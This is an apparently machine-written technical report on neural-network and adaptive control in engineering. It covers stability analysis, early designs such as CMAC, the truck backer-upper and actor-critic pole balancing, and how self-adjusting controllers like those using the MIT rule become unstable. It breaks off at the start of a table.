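# Neural-network control in engineering: what learned controllers did well and where they failed

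## Feedback control and neural networks: the background

Neural-network control uses artificial neural networks, which are functions with many adjustable numbers, to operate physical machines and industrial plants. In conventional control, an engineer works out the controller's settings from a model of the machine, whereas in neural-network control some or all of the settings come from data or trial and error. Engineers have built such controllers since the 1960s and have tried them on aircraft, steel mills, robots and fusion experiments. They have long argued about whether these controllers will keep a machine steady and how to show in advance that they will. This report covers which of the early worries were right, which were answered by later work, and which came back with deep reinforcement learning, the method that trains large networks by trial and error.

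### The feedback loop

A car's cruise control works by feedback. The driver sets a speed, a sensor measures the actual speed, and a computer opens or closes the throttle according to the difference. The throttle changes the speed and the measured speed changes the throttle, so the car and computer form a closed loop. Control engineers call the car the plant, the throttle setting the input, the measured speed the output and the driver's chosen speed the reference. The state is the set of current values needed to predict the plant's motion from its future inputs. Speed alone is nearly enough for a car on a flat road, while a pendulum requires both its angle and its rate of swing.

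Feedback's great merit is that the controller can work without an accurate model. In *Feedback Systems*, a standard textbook, Åström and Murray (2008) simulate a cruise control taking a car from 25 to 30 metres per second. They vary the car's mass from 1000 to 3000 kilograms, and the car still settles at the new speed within about five seconds. The controller uses only the present error and the error accumulated so far. Adding the error's rate of change gives the "PID" controller (proportional, integral, derivative). In a 2002 survey that Åström and Murray quote, 97% of more than eleven thousand regulatory controllers in refining, chemicals and paper-making used PID feedback. A neural network therefore quite often has to outperform a controller with only three parameters to tune.

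Feedback can also do harm. When a microphone is too close to its loudspeaker, the system howls because the loop amplifies its own output. Lag is a common cause of trouble. Heat takes time to reach a thermostat's sensor, so a crude thermostat switches the heater off too late, and the room temperature overshoots and then cycles. A better thermostat switches the heater off a little before the room is warm enough.

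### Which gains are stable

One line of algebra is enough to show the problem. Let x(k) be the plant's deviation from the reference at time step k, and let

x(k+1) = a x(k) + u(k),

where u is the input and a describes how the plant behaves when left alone. This is the one-number version of x(k+1) = Ax(k) + Bu(k), the general linear form that Narendra and Parthasarathy (1990), in *Identification and Control of Dynamical Systems Using Neural Networks*, start from. With a = 0.9 a deviation dies away by itself, much as air drag pulls a car back towards a steady speed. With a = 1.2 it grows by a fifth at every step. The Wright brothers' 1903 Flyer was a plant of this unstable sort, and would crash if the pilot let go of the stick.

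The simplest feedback is u(k) = −K x(k), where the number K is the gain. Substituting this gives x(k+1) = (a − K) x(k), so each step multiplies the deviation by a − K. The deviation shrinks to zero exactly when |a − K| < 1, which means K lies between a − 1 and a + 1. For a = 1.2, the stable gains run from 0.2 to 2.2. A lower gain is too weak to stop the growth, and with a higher gain each correction overshoots zero by more than the deviation it was correcting. K = 1.2 looks ideal because it cancels any deviation in a single step.

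Suppose, though, that the sensor reading arrives one step late, so that u(k) = −K x(k−1). The loop becomes x(k+1) = a x(k) − K x(k−1). Trying solutions of the form z^k leads to z² − a z + K = 0, and the deviation dies out only if both roots have magnitude below one. For a between 0 and 2 this requires a − 1 < K < 1. The "ideal" gain of 1.2 is now outside the range. Starting from a deviation of 1, with no correction yet on its way, the loop produces 1.2, 0.24, −1.15, −1.67, −0.62, 1.26, 2.26, an oscillation that keeps growing. Longer delays leave less room still:

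| Delay in the loop | Stable gains K when a = 1.2 |
|---|---|
| none | 0.2 to 2.2 |
| one step | 0.2 to 1.0 |
| two steps | 0.2 to 0.57 |
| five steps or more | none |

The delay is an example of unmodelled dynamics, which is behaviour of the real plant that the design model leaves out, such as the bending of an aircraft's wing. Robustness is the amount by which the plant may differ from its model before the closed loop fails, and engineers usually accept a slower response to get more of it. A gain of 0.5 is slower than 1.2, because without delay it leaves 70% of the deviation at each step, but the loop stays stable with a delay of one step or even two.

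An operating point is stable if, for any chosen tolerance, every motion that starts close enough to the point stays within that tolerance forever. It is asymptotically stable if those motions also converge to the point. Stability is local if it holds only for motions that start within some distance of the point, and global if it holds wherever they start.

The distinction matters because real actuators have limits. Suppose the input in the example cannot exceed 1 in size. At x = 5, the unstable plant adds 0.2 × 5 = 1 to the deviation at each step, which is the most the actuator can remove. The undelayed controller with K = 1.2 still brings the deviation to zero from any start less than 5 from the reference, but no controller can keep the deviation from growing if it starts further out. A thousand successful trials that all began within 4 of the reference would not reveal this limit.

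### Lyapunov functions

The algebra above worked because the example is linear, meaning that doubling the deviation doubles the response. Neural networks and most machines are nonlinear. Mathematicians worked out exact stability conditions for linear systems over a century, but as Narendra and Parthasarathy point out, engineers can usually establish the stability of nonlinear systems only case by case.

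The main tool for those cases is the Lyapunov function, a generalisation of energy. A ball rolling in a bowl with friction loses energy until it rests at the bottom, and we can know this without calculating its path. For a general system, we look for a function V of the state that is zero at the operating point, positive everywhere else, and decreasing along every motion. If V meets these conditions in some region around the point, the point is at least locally asymptotically stable.

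For the undelayed example V(x) = x² will do. Its change over one step is

V(x(k+1)) − V(x(k)) = [(a − K)² − 1] x(k)²,

which is negative for every nonzero x exactly when |a − K| < 1. That is the same condition as before, reached without solving for the motion. The method also copes with the limited actuator, where the solution is messier: with K = 1.2, V falls from every nonzero start closer than 5 and rises from every start beyond it. For linear systems an engineer can always construct a Lyapunov function by solving a set of linear equations. For nonlinear ones Åström and Murray note that a stable system has such a function under certain conditions, but it may be hard to find, and failure to find one proves nothing either way.

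A stability proof for a learned controller applies only to the plant model used in the proof. With K = 1.2 and no delay, V drops to zero in one step, but the same controller diverges on a plant with a one-step delay. To prove anything about the delayed loop, one has to include the previous reading in the state and find a new function of the current and previous readings.

### Neural networks and how they learn

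A neural network consists of simple units. Each unit multiplies its inputs by numbers called weights, adds the results and a constant, and passes the sum through a fixed curve, often an S-shaped one. The outputs of one layer of units are the inputs to the next. A very small network with one input, two units in the middle and one output has seven adjustable numbers. Its graph is a pair of smooth steps, and changing the numbers shifts, steepens or scales them. More units give more steps, and a large enough network can approximate practically any continuous function over a bounded range, a property called universal approximation.

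Training is the search for good weights. The usual method, gradient descent, measures the error E on examples, computes how E changes with each weight w, and moves every weight slightly in the direction that reduces E, replacing w by w − α ∂E/∂w, where α is a small step size. Backpropagation computes those derivatives efficiently by applying the chain rule from the last layer back to the first.

Suppose an engineer doesn't know the value of a in the example plant and predicts the next state as w x(k) + u(k), starting with w = 0.8 when the true value is 1.2. At x = 2 with no input, the prediction is 1.6 and the plant goes to 2.4. If E is half the squared error and α = 0.1, the rule adds 0.1 × 0.8 × 2 = 0.16, and w becomes 0.96. Repeating the step brings w closer to 1.2. Real networks adjust thousands or millions of weights at once, and with so many weights, a good fit to the data can be misleading.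 Even a network with 61 adjustable numbers can pass exactly through 15 noisy measurements and still miss the curve that produced them, and where there were no measurements its output may be almost anything.

A neural-network controller can learn before it is used or while it is running. In offline learning, the engineer freezes the weights before use, so the machine runs the same fixed function that was tested, however complicated it is. In online learning, the weights keep changing during operation, so they become part of the closed loop's state. The learning rule then forms a second feedback loop around the first, and this second loop can become unstable in its own ways. With online learning, the controller can adjust to unforeseen changes, such as damage to a wing. Adaptive control, the older field in which a controller's parameters change while it runs, began with the same aim. Annaswamy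 and Fradkov (2021), in *A Historical Perspective of Adaptive Control and Learning*, trace the field to autopilot research in the 1950s, when fixed gains threatened to confine high-performance aircraft to a small part of their flight envelope, the range of speeds and altitudes at which they can fly.

Reinforcement learning trains a controller without examples of the right answer. The controller, called a policy in this field, tries inputs, and a formula chosen by the engineer scores the results with a number called the reward. For the example plant, the reward at each step could be −x² − 0.1u², which penalises both deviation and effort. The training algorithm then changes the policy to raise the total reward over time. Many versions also use a second function that estimates how much reward is still to come from a given state. Training requires trying actions whose results are uncertain, which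 can be expensive on a physical machine. Control theorists had met this difficulty before. Annaswamy and Fradkov connect it with Feldbaum's "dual control" of 1960, in which a controller must probe the plant to gain information while acting cautiously enough to keep it stable. Reinforcement learning took shape towards the end of the 1980s, and in 1992 Richard Sutton and colleagues published a paper titled *Reinforcement Learning Is Direct Adaptive Optimal Control*.

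### The evidence behind a conventional controller

Engineers judged learned controllers against the methods they already had, which in aviation were well developed. They design a conventional flight controller using a model of the aircraft, knowing that no individual aircraft matches the model exactly. Rushby, in *Certification for Adaptive Controls*, attributes some of the mismatch to differences in actuator performance, rivets, dents, paint, dirt, weight and weight distribution. Engineers allow for these differences with stability margins. The gain margin is the factor by which the loop's gain could rise before the loop becomes unstable. In the undelayed example with K = 0.5, it is 2.2 / 0.5 = 4.4, and a two-step delay cuts it to about 1.1. The phase margin is the extra lag the loop could tolerate before becoming unstable, measured in degrees of an oscillation's cycle.

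Åström and Murray give 2 to 5 as reasonable gain margins and 30 to 60 degrees as reasonable phase margins. A flight-test course at Purdue University asks student teams for margins of at least 6 decibels (a factor of two) and 45 degrees. The specification MIL-F-9490D sets such requirements for American military aircraft, and Nguyen's *Verifiable Adaptive Control with Analytical Stability Margins by Optimal Control Modification* describes them as a safeguard against effects missing from the model. But Åström and Murray construct a loop with a gain margin of 266 and a phase margin of 70 degrees that oscillates badly, because a modest combined change in gain and phase would bring it close to instability.

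Margins hold at one operating condition, but an aircraft passes through many, so engineers usually use gain scheduling. *Closing the Certification Gaps in Adaptive Flight Control Software* (Jacklin, 2008) describes this method from NASA's perspective. Engineers choose a set of gains for each of a finite number of speeds, altitudes and aircraft configurations, and the flight computer selects among them. Each set is an ordinary fixed controller, so engineers can check it by simulation and flight test at the condition for which they chose it.

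The testing moves in stages from desktop simulation to more detailed models of the aerodynamics and structure, then to simulations that include the actual flight computer and other hardware. A test pilot may then fly the system in a moving simulator before it is tested on the aircraft itself. All of these tests depend on requirements that can be written in advance, and Jacklin finds those much harder to state for a controller meant to deal with the unforeseen.

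A network with frozen weights can go through the same stages, but gain and phase margins come from linear theory and describe the network only near one operating point at a time. The procedure suits online learning much less well, because the gains may change a minute after they pass the test. When Nguyen wrote, engineers also had no standard tool for computing the stability margins of a nonlinear adaptive controller.

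## Where a network can sit in a control loop: the early designs and surveys

Between 1975 and 1992, engineers tried neural networks in nearly every position in the control loop. The position determines what data the network trains on and what conditions the plant must meet for training to work. Most designs of the period fit one of seven roles, and many combine several.

| Role | What goes in and what comes out | What the network trains on | What the design assumes |
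|---|---|---|---|
| Copy of a controller | Measurements and reference in, plant input out | Inputs that a working controller or a person gave | The teacher already does the job well |
| Plant model | Recent inputs and outputs in, predicted next output out | Recorded plant data | The data cover the conditions of later use |
| Plant inverse | Desired next output in, plant input out | The same data, read backwards | Each desired output has one suitable input |
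| Internal-model control | A model and an inverse side by side | Plant data | The plant is stable without feedback |
| Model-reference adaptive control | Measurements and reference in, plant input out | The gap between the plant's response and an ideal one, or a plant model fitted first | Some controller can produce the ideal response |
| Predictive control | Trial inputs in, predicted future outputs out | Plant data | The model stays accurate for several steps, and there is time to search |
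| Adaptive critic | State in, estimate of future reward or failure out | Rewards or failures during trials | The plant can afford to fail many times |

### Copying a controller: Albus's CMAC

The simplest way to get a neural controller is to copy a controller that works. The engineer records the measurements the controller receives and the inputs it sends to the plant, then trains the network to give the same inputs for the same measurements. In *Neural Networks for Control Systems*, a guide to a special issue he edited for a control-engineering magazine, Antsaklis (1990) describes a two-link robot arm that learned a tennis-like swing this way. Handelman, Lane and Gelfand first wrote rules that could make the swing, then used them to train a network. They kept the rules in place to supervise the network and retrain it when conditions changed. A copy can save computing time or capture a skill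 that nobody has managed to put into equations, but copying alone gives it no way to improve on the original.

The earliest of the well-known designs, the Cerebellar Model Articulation Controller (CMAC), also learned from a teacher. James Albus designed it at the US National Bureau of Standards for robot arms. The usual method at the time used the arm's geometry to relate the hand's velocity v to the joint speeds q through v = J q, where the matrix J changes with the joint angles. A computer inverted J to find the joint speeds for a chosen hand velocity. In *A New Approach to Manipulator Control*, Albus (1975) argued that such equations become unmanageable once flexing, twisting, force and touch all matter, and proposed looking the answer up in a table.

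A plain table with an entry for every combination of measurements would be far too big. Ten measurements with thirty distinguishable values each would need 30¹⁰ entries, about 590 trillion. CMAC instead spreads each answer over several memory locations, and similar situations share some of them. In Albus's one-dimensional illustration, each input value selects four locations, neighbouring values share three of them, and the output is the sum of the four stored numbers.

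Suppose all the stored numbers start at zero and the correct output for input 3 is 8. The learning rule divides the error equally and adds 2 to each of the four selected numbers, so the output at 3 becomes 8. The same update raises the output to 6 at inputs 2 and 4, to 4 at inputs 1 and 5, and to 2 at input 6, but leaves it at 0 from input 7 onwards. A robot arm needs this pattern because nearly identical situations usually call for nearly identical joint commands, while distant ones may call for unrelated commands.

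When two inputs share stored numbers, correcting the output for one can make the output for the other wrong. Albus called this learning interference. If the correct output at input 4 is 0, the rule subtracts 1.5 from each of its four numbers. Input 3 uses three of those numbers, so its output drops from 8 to 3.5. Alternating training between the two inputs eventually corrects both outputs.

To fit the table into a real memory, Albus used hashing, a standard computing technique that assigns the enormous set of addresses pseudo-randomly to a small set of physical ones. Unrelated inputs will then sometimes share a location. He calculated that in a memory of 2000 locations, with 20 selected at a time, two unrelated inputs share no locations 82% of the time and more than one location less than 2% of the time. This accidental sharing has the same effect as interference, so the same repeated training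 deals with it.

Albus left open how much memory, computing time and training a practical CMAC would need, and how accurate it would be. *A New Approach to Manipulator Control*, a later NIST history that he prepared himself, describes CMAC's short-term impact as modest, because interest in neural networks had collapsed by the time he published. Robotics researchers returned to CMAC around 1990. According to NIST, Miller and others found that it typically learned at least ten times faster than backpropagation. Each CMAC correction changes only a few weights, whereas backpropagation usually changes all of them.

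### Modelling the plant

A network that models the plant predicts the next output. An ordinary layered network has no memory, so the engineer has to supply the plant's recent history along with the present input:

ŷ(k+1) = N[y(k), y(k−1), …, u(k), u(k−1), …],

where N is the network and ŷ its prediction. More history can make the model more accurate, but as Antsaklis (1992), in *Neural Networks in Control Systems*, points out, it also adds weights and lengthens training. Engineers chose the number of units largely by trying several networks.

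A network that models a plant can take as input either the plant's past measured outputs or its own past predictions. Using its own predictions turns the model into a feedback loop that may itself be unstable. Narendra and Parthasarathy noted that after two decades of work nobody knew the conditions under which this arrangement converges, even for linear plants. They therefore fed the network measured outputs during training, an arrangement they call series-parallel, and switched to its own predictions only afterward.

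One of Narendra and Parthasarathy's simulations shows another way a good fit can mislead. The plant was y(k+1) = 0.3 y(k) + 0.6 y(k−1) + f(u(k)), and only f was unknown. A network with one input, layers of 20 and 10 units and one output, 261 weights in all, learned f online while the input traced a slow sine wave. The model followed the plant almost at once, but it stopped following when they froze the weights at step 500. The network had been refitting its weights to whichever part of f the sine wave was passing through, and had never represented the whole function at once. It took 50,000 steps of random input to train a network that predicted well with its weights frozen, including on a combination of two sine waves.

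The best-known use of a plant model from this period is Nguyen and Widrow's truck backer-upper of 1990, which steered a simulated trailer truck backwards to a loading dock. Reversing a trailer is awkward because the driver must first steer the "wrong" way, and nobody can easily list the correct steering angle for every position. The only natural error is how far the truck ends up from where it should be. To reduce that error E by changing a controller weight w, one needs the chain rule,

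∂E/∂w = (∂E/∂y) (∂y/∂u) (∂u/∂w),

and the middle factor, the effect of the input on the output, belongs to the plant. Nguyen and Widrow got it from a second network. As Antsaklis describes the method, an emulator network first learned how the truck moves, and the controller network then learned by controlling the emulator. Backpropagation can run through the emulator because it is a network too, and it has to run back through every step of the manoeuvre. The finished controller then steered the truck, and both networks could go on learning as they followed it.

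This design removes the need for a teacher, but any mistake in the emulator becomes a mistake in the controller's training. Correcting the controller after training also requires another mechanism. *An Integrated Architecture of Adaptive Neural Network Control for Dynamic Systems* trains a controller through a network model by the same chain rule and explains that the resulting feedforward controller cannot adapt because it lacks error feedback.

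### Inverting the plant

An inverse controller computes the input that will produce a desired output. The "ideal" gain of 1.2 in the earlier one-line example was an inverse controller, and a one-step delay was enough to make it unstable.

To train an inverse model, the engineer applies varied inputs to the plant, records the outputs, and trains a network to recover u(k) from y(k) and y(k+1). In use, the desired next output replaces y(k+1). *Neural Networks*, a set of University of Auckland course notes on control, describes the general approach, in which the network learns some awkward property of the plant, often a nonlinearity, and compensates for it so that the plant is easier to control. A simple PI controller (a PID controller without the rate-of-change term) can then correct the inverse's remaining errors.

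The difficulty is that a suitable inverse may not exist. If the output is u², then inputs of 1 and −1 both give an output of 1, and a network trained on both to minimise squared error will settle on their average, 0, which gives the wrong output altogether. A subtler trouble arises when the plant responds to the present and previous inputs together. Narendra and Parthasarathy simulated a plant whose output depended on u(k) + 0.8 u(k−1), and then the same plant with 1.1 in place of 0.8. To give this sum a desired value v(k) in the modified plant, the controller must set

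u(k) = v(k) − 1.1 u(k−1).

Any mismatch in the input now flips sign and grows by a tenth at every step, so after sixty steps it is about 300 times as large. With a factor of 0.8 instead of 1.1, it would have died away. In the simulation, the output error tended to zero while the input grew without bound, so a plot of the output alone would have suggested excellent control. A real actuator would soon have reached its limit. Control engineers call a plant with this property non-minimum-phase, and exact inversion is the wrong method for it however well the network fits.

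Gomi and Kawato's feedback-error learning avoids the need to record inverse data in advance. *Neural Network Control for a Closed-Loop System Using Feedback-Error-Learning* (Gomi and Kawato, 1993) describes a scheme in which a conventional feedback controller and a network both contribute to the plant's input, and the controller's output serves as the error signal that trains the network. If the controller is still correcting the plant, the network has not yet supplied the right input, so the weights change to move the network's output in the same direction as the correction. As the network improves, the feedback controller contributes less, but it remains in place in case something goes wrong. The scheme assumes that the conventional controller can at least keep the plant under control while the network learns.

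### Internal-model control

Internal-model control uses a model and an inverse together. The same input goes to the plant and the model, and only the difference between their outputs goes back to the inverse controller. A plant with no dynamics shows why this helps. Let the output be y = g u + d, where g is the plant's gain and d an unknown constant disturbance. The model predicts m u, with m not quite equal to g, and the controller inverts the model after subtracting the observed discrepancy from the reference r:

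u = [r − (y − m u)] / m.

Multiplying by m and cancelling m u gives y = r, so the output settles exactly on the reference even though the model is wrong and the disturbance is unmeasured. A plain inverse, u = r/m, would have left an output error from both the wrong model and the disturbance.

The algebra assumes that the loop settles. If the controller updates once per step from the latest measurement, each step multiplies the error by 1 − g/m, so the loop converges only if g has the same sign as m and is less than twice as large. The dynamics of real plants usually make this condition stricter. The plant must also be stable on its own, because with a perfect model and no disturbance, the discrepancy is zero and there is no feedback. The two networks must also be accurate inverses of each other, since the cancellation depends on it.

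### Model-reference adaptive control: one plant worked through

In model-reference adaptive control, the engineer specifies a simple stable system, the reference model, that responds the way the plant should. The controller's parameters then change to reduce the difference between the plant's output and the reference model's. A direct scheme adjusts the controller from that difference, while an indirect scheme first estimates the plant and then designs the controller as if the estimate were correct. With neural networks, the direct scheme has the same problem as with the truck, because the unknown plant lies between the controller's weights and the error. Narendra and Parthasarathy wrote in 1990 that no method for direct adjustment was yet available for such plants, and they used the indirect scheme.

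Their last example is a good one to follow through. The plant is

y(k+1) = f(y(k)) + g(u(k)), with f(y) = y/(1 + y²) and g(u) = u³,

and the reference model is

y_m(k+1) = 0.6 y_m(k) + r(k).

The learning system started with the form of the plant's equation, in which the next output is a function f of the present output plus a function g of the present input, but without f and g themselves. One network learned f and another learned g. Each had one input, hidden layers of 20 and 10 units, and one output. Narendra and Parthasarathy drove the plant with random inputs between −2 and 2 and adjusted the weights at each of 100,000 steps, using a step size of 0.1. The plant's output stayed between −10 and 10 during training, so the estimate of f was good only over that range.

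Next they needed to invert g. A third network learned, over 25,000 steps with inputs between −4 and 4, to undo the network that imitated g. The control input was then

u(k) = ĝ⁻¹[0.6 y(k) + r(k) − f̂(y(k))],

where the hats mark the networks' estimates. For example, if y(k) = 1 and r(k) = 0.5, the next output should be 0.6 + 0.5 = 1.1. The plant will supply f(1) = 0.5 by itself, so the input has to supply the remaining 0.6, and u is the cube root of 0.6, about 0.84. With perfect estimates the tracking error would shrink to 60% of its size at every step. Narendra and Parthasarathy tested the controller on a reference made of two sine waves, with periods of 25 and 10 steps, and found the plant's output almost indistinguishable from the reference model's.

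The result is good, but this is an easy plant. With no input, its output is at most 0.5 after one step, because y/(1 + y²) never exceeds 0.5. The simulation had no noise and no delay beyond the one step in the equation, and the designers gave the networks the equation's form. Even so, the networks took 125,000 training steps to learn two functions of one variable each.

Learning and controlling at the same time was harder to get right. On another simulated plant, Narendra and Parthasarathy updated the model and the controller at every step from the start, and the output stayed bounded. When they updated both only every ten steps, the output became unbounded. They concluded that the model must be accurate enough before control begins, and that the update intervals must be chosen carefully.

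A third plant had two unknown coefficients whose true values were 1 and 0.8. After 50,000 steps of random input, the estimates were 1.005 and 0.8023. When learning and control began together with a single sine wave as reference, the estimates went to 4.71 and 3.59, but the tracking error tended to zero. Good tracking therefore does not show that the learned model is right, and a different reference signal may expose the model's errors.

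Narendra and Parthasarathy stated what a rigorous solution would need. In every example, the plant's output stayed bounded for the permitted inputs and the input acted after exactly one step. Successful control also required the plant to be minimum-phase. The control designs assumed that the necessary inverse functions exist and that networks can approximate them. The engineer must also assume that the inputs can steer the state, that the state can be determined from recent inputs and outputs, and that some setting of the controller's weights makes the plant match the reference model. For general nonlinear plants, there were few practical ways to check these assumptions. Narendra and Parthasarathy also warned that gradient descent can itself cause instability if the step size is too large, and called for learning rules with proven stability.

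### Predictive control and the adaptive critic

Predictive control uses a plant model at every step. The controller tests different series of future inputs on the model, picks the one with the lowest predicted cost, applies only its first input, and repeats the search at the next step with a new measurement. The cost normally combines tracking error with control effort. A neural network can serve as the model, and the method does not require an inverse model of the plant. It can also handle actuator limits, because the search excludes inputs that the actuator cannot deliver.

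How far ahead the controller looks matters a good deal. Take the earlier unstable plant, x(k+1) = 1.2 x(k) + u(k), and look only one step ahead, with cost x(k+1)² + λ u(k)². Setting the derivative with respect to u(k) to zero gives

u(k) = −[1.2/(1 + λ)] x(k).

With λ = 0 this is the one-step inverse again. With λ = 1.4 the gain is 0.5, which tolerated a delay of up to two steps. If λ exceeds 5, the gain falls below 0.2 and the controlled plant is unstable, even though the controller is minimizing its cost function correctly. It looks only one step ahead, so it reduces effort now and ignores the much larger deviation later. A longer horizon includes that deviation in the cost function, but requires more computing and relies more on the model's long-range predictions.

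An adaptive critic handles distant consequences differently, by learning to estimate them. The first clear example is the pole balancer of Barto, Sutton and Anderson. A pole is hinged to the top of a cart, and the controller pushes the cart to keep the pole upright. The task was already an old favourite. Engineer on Disk's *A Survey of Neural Network Applications in Robotics* traces it to Widrow and Smith, who balanced a pole in the early 1960s by pushing with full force in one direction or the other. Hu and Fellman (1994) trace the learning method to Michie and Chambers's BOXES program, which divided the possible states into regions.

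The system in Barto, Sutton and Anderson's *Neuronlike adaptive elements that can solve difficult learning control problems* (1983) had only a failure signal to learn from, without a model or a teacher. The signal came when the pole fell too far or the cart hit the end of its track. A failure may come long after the push that caused it, so the signal gives little direct help in deciding which push to change.

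Their answer was to use two learning elements. One chooses the push. The other, the critic, learns a prediction p for each region of states, which becomes more negative as failure becomes more likely. After each step the critic computes

δ = r + γ p(next) − p(now),

where r is −1 on failure and 0 otherwise, and γ is a number slightly below 1 that discounts later events. Suppose that earlier falls have brought p to −0.5 in some region near the edge, while p is still 0 in a neighbouring region. With γ = 0.95, a push that moves the cart and pole from the neighbouring region into the dangerous one gives δ = −0.475. The controller becomes less likely to repeat that push, even though nothing has fallen yet. The neighbouring region's own prediction also drops, and over many trials the warning spreads back to earlier and earlier states.

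The arrangement is now called actor-critic, as in its designers' retrospective, *Looking Back on the Actor-Critic Architecture*. It needs a plant that can fail repeatedly at little cost, as a simulated pole can but few industrial machines can. Each region must also be small enough that one push suits every state in it, but smaller regions take longer to learn. Hu and Fellman combined a table of links between states with CMAC's overlapping addresses, and reported a threefold cut in learning time in simulation and a twelvefold cut in computation on a hardware pole balancer.

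Sutton, Barto and Williams (1991) connected this work with control theory at the American Control Conference. They distinguished tracking, where the designer supplies the desired path, from optimisation, where the controller has to find good behaviour itself. They argued that reinforcement learning is a computationally simple and direct way to optimise the control of nonlinear plants adaptively. Their main example was Q-learning, which estimates the future reward of each possible action in each state without building a plant model. The proofs they relied on covered Markov decision problems, in which the present state and action fix the probabilities of what happens next. A robot with an unmeasured delay or a flexing arm meets that condition only if the state includes the missing information.

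### The surveys of 1990 to 1992

The special issue that Antsaklis edited for *IEEE Control Systems Magazine* in April 1990 contained eleven articles. He saw networks as a response to a real need to control increasingly complex plants with less advance knowledge of them. Their main attractions were learning and massively parallel computation. He wrote that "the jury is still out" on the best uses of networks, and he expected the field to fade quickly if it did not solve problems that other methods had failed to solve. The issue left out complete proofs, and he urged later researchers to be mathematically rigorous.

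Much of the evidence came from simulation. All eleven of Narendra and Parthasarathy's examples were simulated, and Antsaklis describes only two of the eleven articles in his issue as experimental. In one, Nagata, Sekiguchi and Asakawa had mobile robots play a form of cops and robbers. In the other, Sanner and Akin used trained networks to control the pitch of an underwater robot. Their networks performed as earlier simulations had predicted, but a single serial microprocessor could take too long to compute the control action. Such a delay can also destabilize the system, and this problem does not appear in a simulation that assumes the controller computes instantly.

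Direct comparisons with conventional methods were also scarce. In an early one, published in the same issue, Kraft and Campagna tested a CMAC controller against two conventional adaptive controllers on the same simple plant. One was a model-reference controller, and the other was a self-tuning regulator, which keeps re-estimating the plant and recalculating its gains. Antsaklis considered such tests essential if engineers were to use neural controllers at all. A common test plant makes the comparison fairer, but conventional adaptive control is strongest on simple plants, and the argument for networks was based on complicated nonlinear ones.

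In *Comparison of Four Methods of Robot Trajectory Control*, Pham and Yildirim (2002) later tested controllers on a harder plant, a robot. They compared PID and computed-torque control with a neural inverse controller and neural internal-model control. The computed-torque method calculates joint torques from the robot's equations of motion. Neural internal-model control adapted best when the robot's dynamic parameters changed. Pham and Yildirim found the plain inverse controller difficult to implement, so the internal-model version's advantage seems to come as much from the surrounding loop as from the network.

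In *Neural networks for control systems*, Hunt, Sbarbaro and colleagues (1992) surveyed the applications in notation familiar to control engineers. They emphasised the promise of networks for modelling, identifying and controlling nonlinear plants, and set out areas for further research. Antsaklis, introducing a second special issue that year, described 1990 as a time of "many hopes" and "fewer accomplishments". He reported steady progress since then but no great leaps, and welcomed a move away from applying large networks blindly and towards more specific problems. The issue's seven articles included a controller by Narendra and Mukhopadhyay for handling structural failures. It first recognised the type of failure and switched to a stored fixed controller known to stabilise the plant, then let a network adapt to improve the response.

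Backpropagation was slow, and engineers still chose network sizes by trial. Proving stability was the larger problem. Antsaklis could point to working applications, but wrote that it was hard to prove the usual properties of a control system once it contained a neural network. He did not find this surprising, because adaptive control had already posed serious mathematical difficulties even with linear controllers on linear plants.

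## How a controller that adjusts itself can become unstable

Control engineers distrusted learning in the loop well before neural networks arrived. By the late 1980s they had seen self-adjusting controllers go unstable in mathematical analysis, in simulation and in flight. Those controllers adjusted only a handful of numbers, and the plants they controlled were often linear, so engineers had little reason to trust a network with hundreds of weights.

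Annaswamy and Fradkov trace the engineering definition of adaptive control to Drenick and Shahbender, who in 1957 called a control system adaptive if it monitored its own performance and adjusted its parameters to perform better.

Designers usually want the learning rule to change the parameters much more slowly than the control loop corrects a deviation, so that the controller is nearly fixed during any one correction. They also want learning to be much faster than changes in the plant, so that the parameters keep up. If an aircraft's loop settles in a second and its dynamics change over several minutes, learning can take about twenty seconds. If the dynamics change within a few seconds, as they may when an aircraft re-enters the atmosphere, no learning speed meets both conditions.

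### The MIT rule

In 1958 Whitaker and colleagues at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology proposed what became known as the MIT rule. It is gradient descent running continuously while the plant operates:

dθ/dt = −g e ∂e/∂θ,

where θ is a controller parameter, e is the difference between the plant's output and a reference model's, and g sets the learning speed. Anderson (2005), in *Failures of Adaptive Control Theory and their Resolution*, counts the rule's unpredictable failure among the reasons why practitioners were right to be distrustful.

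A self-adjusting controller can become unstable even when the plant is just a weight on a damped spring. The plant obeys y″ + a y′ + b y = k_p u, where each prime denotes a rate of change and only the gain k_p is unknown. The reference model has the same form with a chosen gain k_m. The controller multiplies the command r by an adjustable number k_c, so u = k_c r. The correct value of k_c is k_m/k_p. For this plant, ∂e/∂k_c is proportional to the model's output y_m, so the rule becomes dk_c/dt = −g e y_m.

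Set a, b, k_m and k_p all to 1 and hold the command at a constant R. The model's output settles at R. Writing x for the remaining gain error k_c − 1,

e″ + e′ + e = R x and x′ = −g R e.

Solutions of the form e^(st) require s³ + s² + s + gR² = 0, and errors die out only if gR² is below 1. (For other values of the damping and gains, with b still 1, g k_m k_p R² must be below a.) With g = 0.5 and R = 1, gR² is 0.5, and an error shrinks to a little over a quarter of its size in each cycle. With R = 2, gR² is 2, and the error grows to about two and a half times its size in each 5.2-second cycle.

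The plant is stable and the controller doesn't use the output to compute the input, so the system is stable for every fixed value of k_c, and only learning makes it unstable. With a fixed linear controller, doubling R from 1 to 2 would simply double every signal. An engineer who tuned and thoroughly tested g at R = 1 would have had no warning of the instability at R = 2.

Lag causes the instability, as with the crude thermostat. The weight takes time to respond to a new gain, and the rule keeps changing the gain in the meantime. Slower learning helps, but the learning speed depends on R², so it is hard to find one setting that suits every command. With g = 0.05, the loop is stable up to about R = 4.5, but the gain takes about 20 seconds to get most of the way to its correct value at R = 1, and more than half an hour at R = 0.1. Later rules often reduce this dependence by dividing the adjustment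 by a measure of the signals' size.

In the mid-1960s researchers began to derive the learning rule from a Lyapunov function. Suppose the plant responds faster, so that e′ = −e + R x, and take V = e² + x²/g. With the same rule, x′ = −g R e, the terms containing x cancel and V′ = −2e², so V never increases, whatever the values of g and R. By about 1980 proofs of this kind covered broad classes of linear plants. They depended on assumptions about how directly the input acts on the output, and the weight on a spring does not satisfy the simplest of these.

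### Bursting and persistent excitation

A learning rule can also go wrong because control has been good for too long. Consider the plant y′ = −c y + b u. An indirect adaptive controller estimates b and c and sets

u = [d r − (d − c_est) y] / b_est.

When the estimates are correct, deviations from the command decay as e^(−dt), and engineers say that the loop has a pole at −d. If the pole were positive, the deviations would grow.

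Let b = c = 1 and d = 5, and hold the command constant. Once the output settles, the data satisfy 0 = −c y + b u, which fixes only the ratio of c to b. Every pair with b_est = c_est fits the data perfectly, whether both estimates are 1, 0.1 or −0.5. Small measurement noise can therefore move the two estimates together without producing any error that would bring them back. But the true pole of the loop is −bd/b_est, or −5/b_est here:

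| b_est = c_est | True pole | Feedback gain on y |
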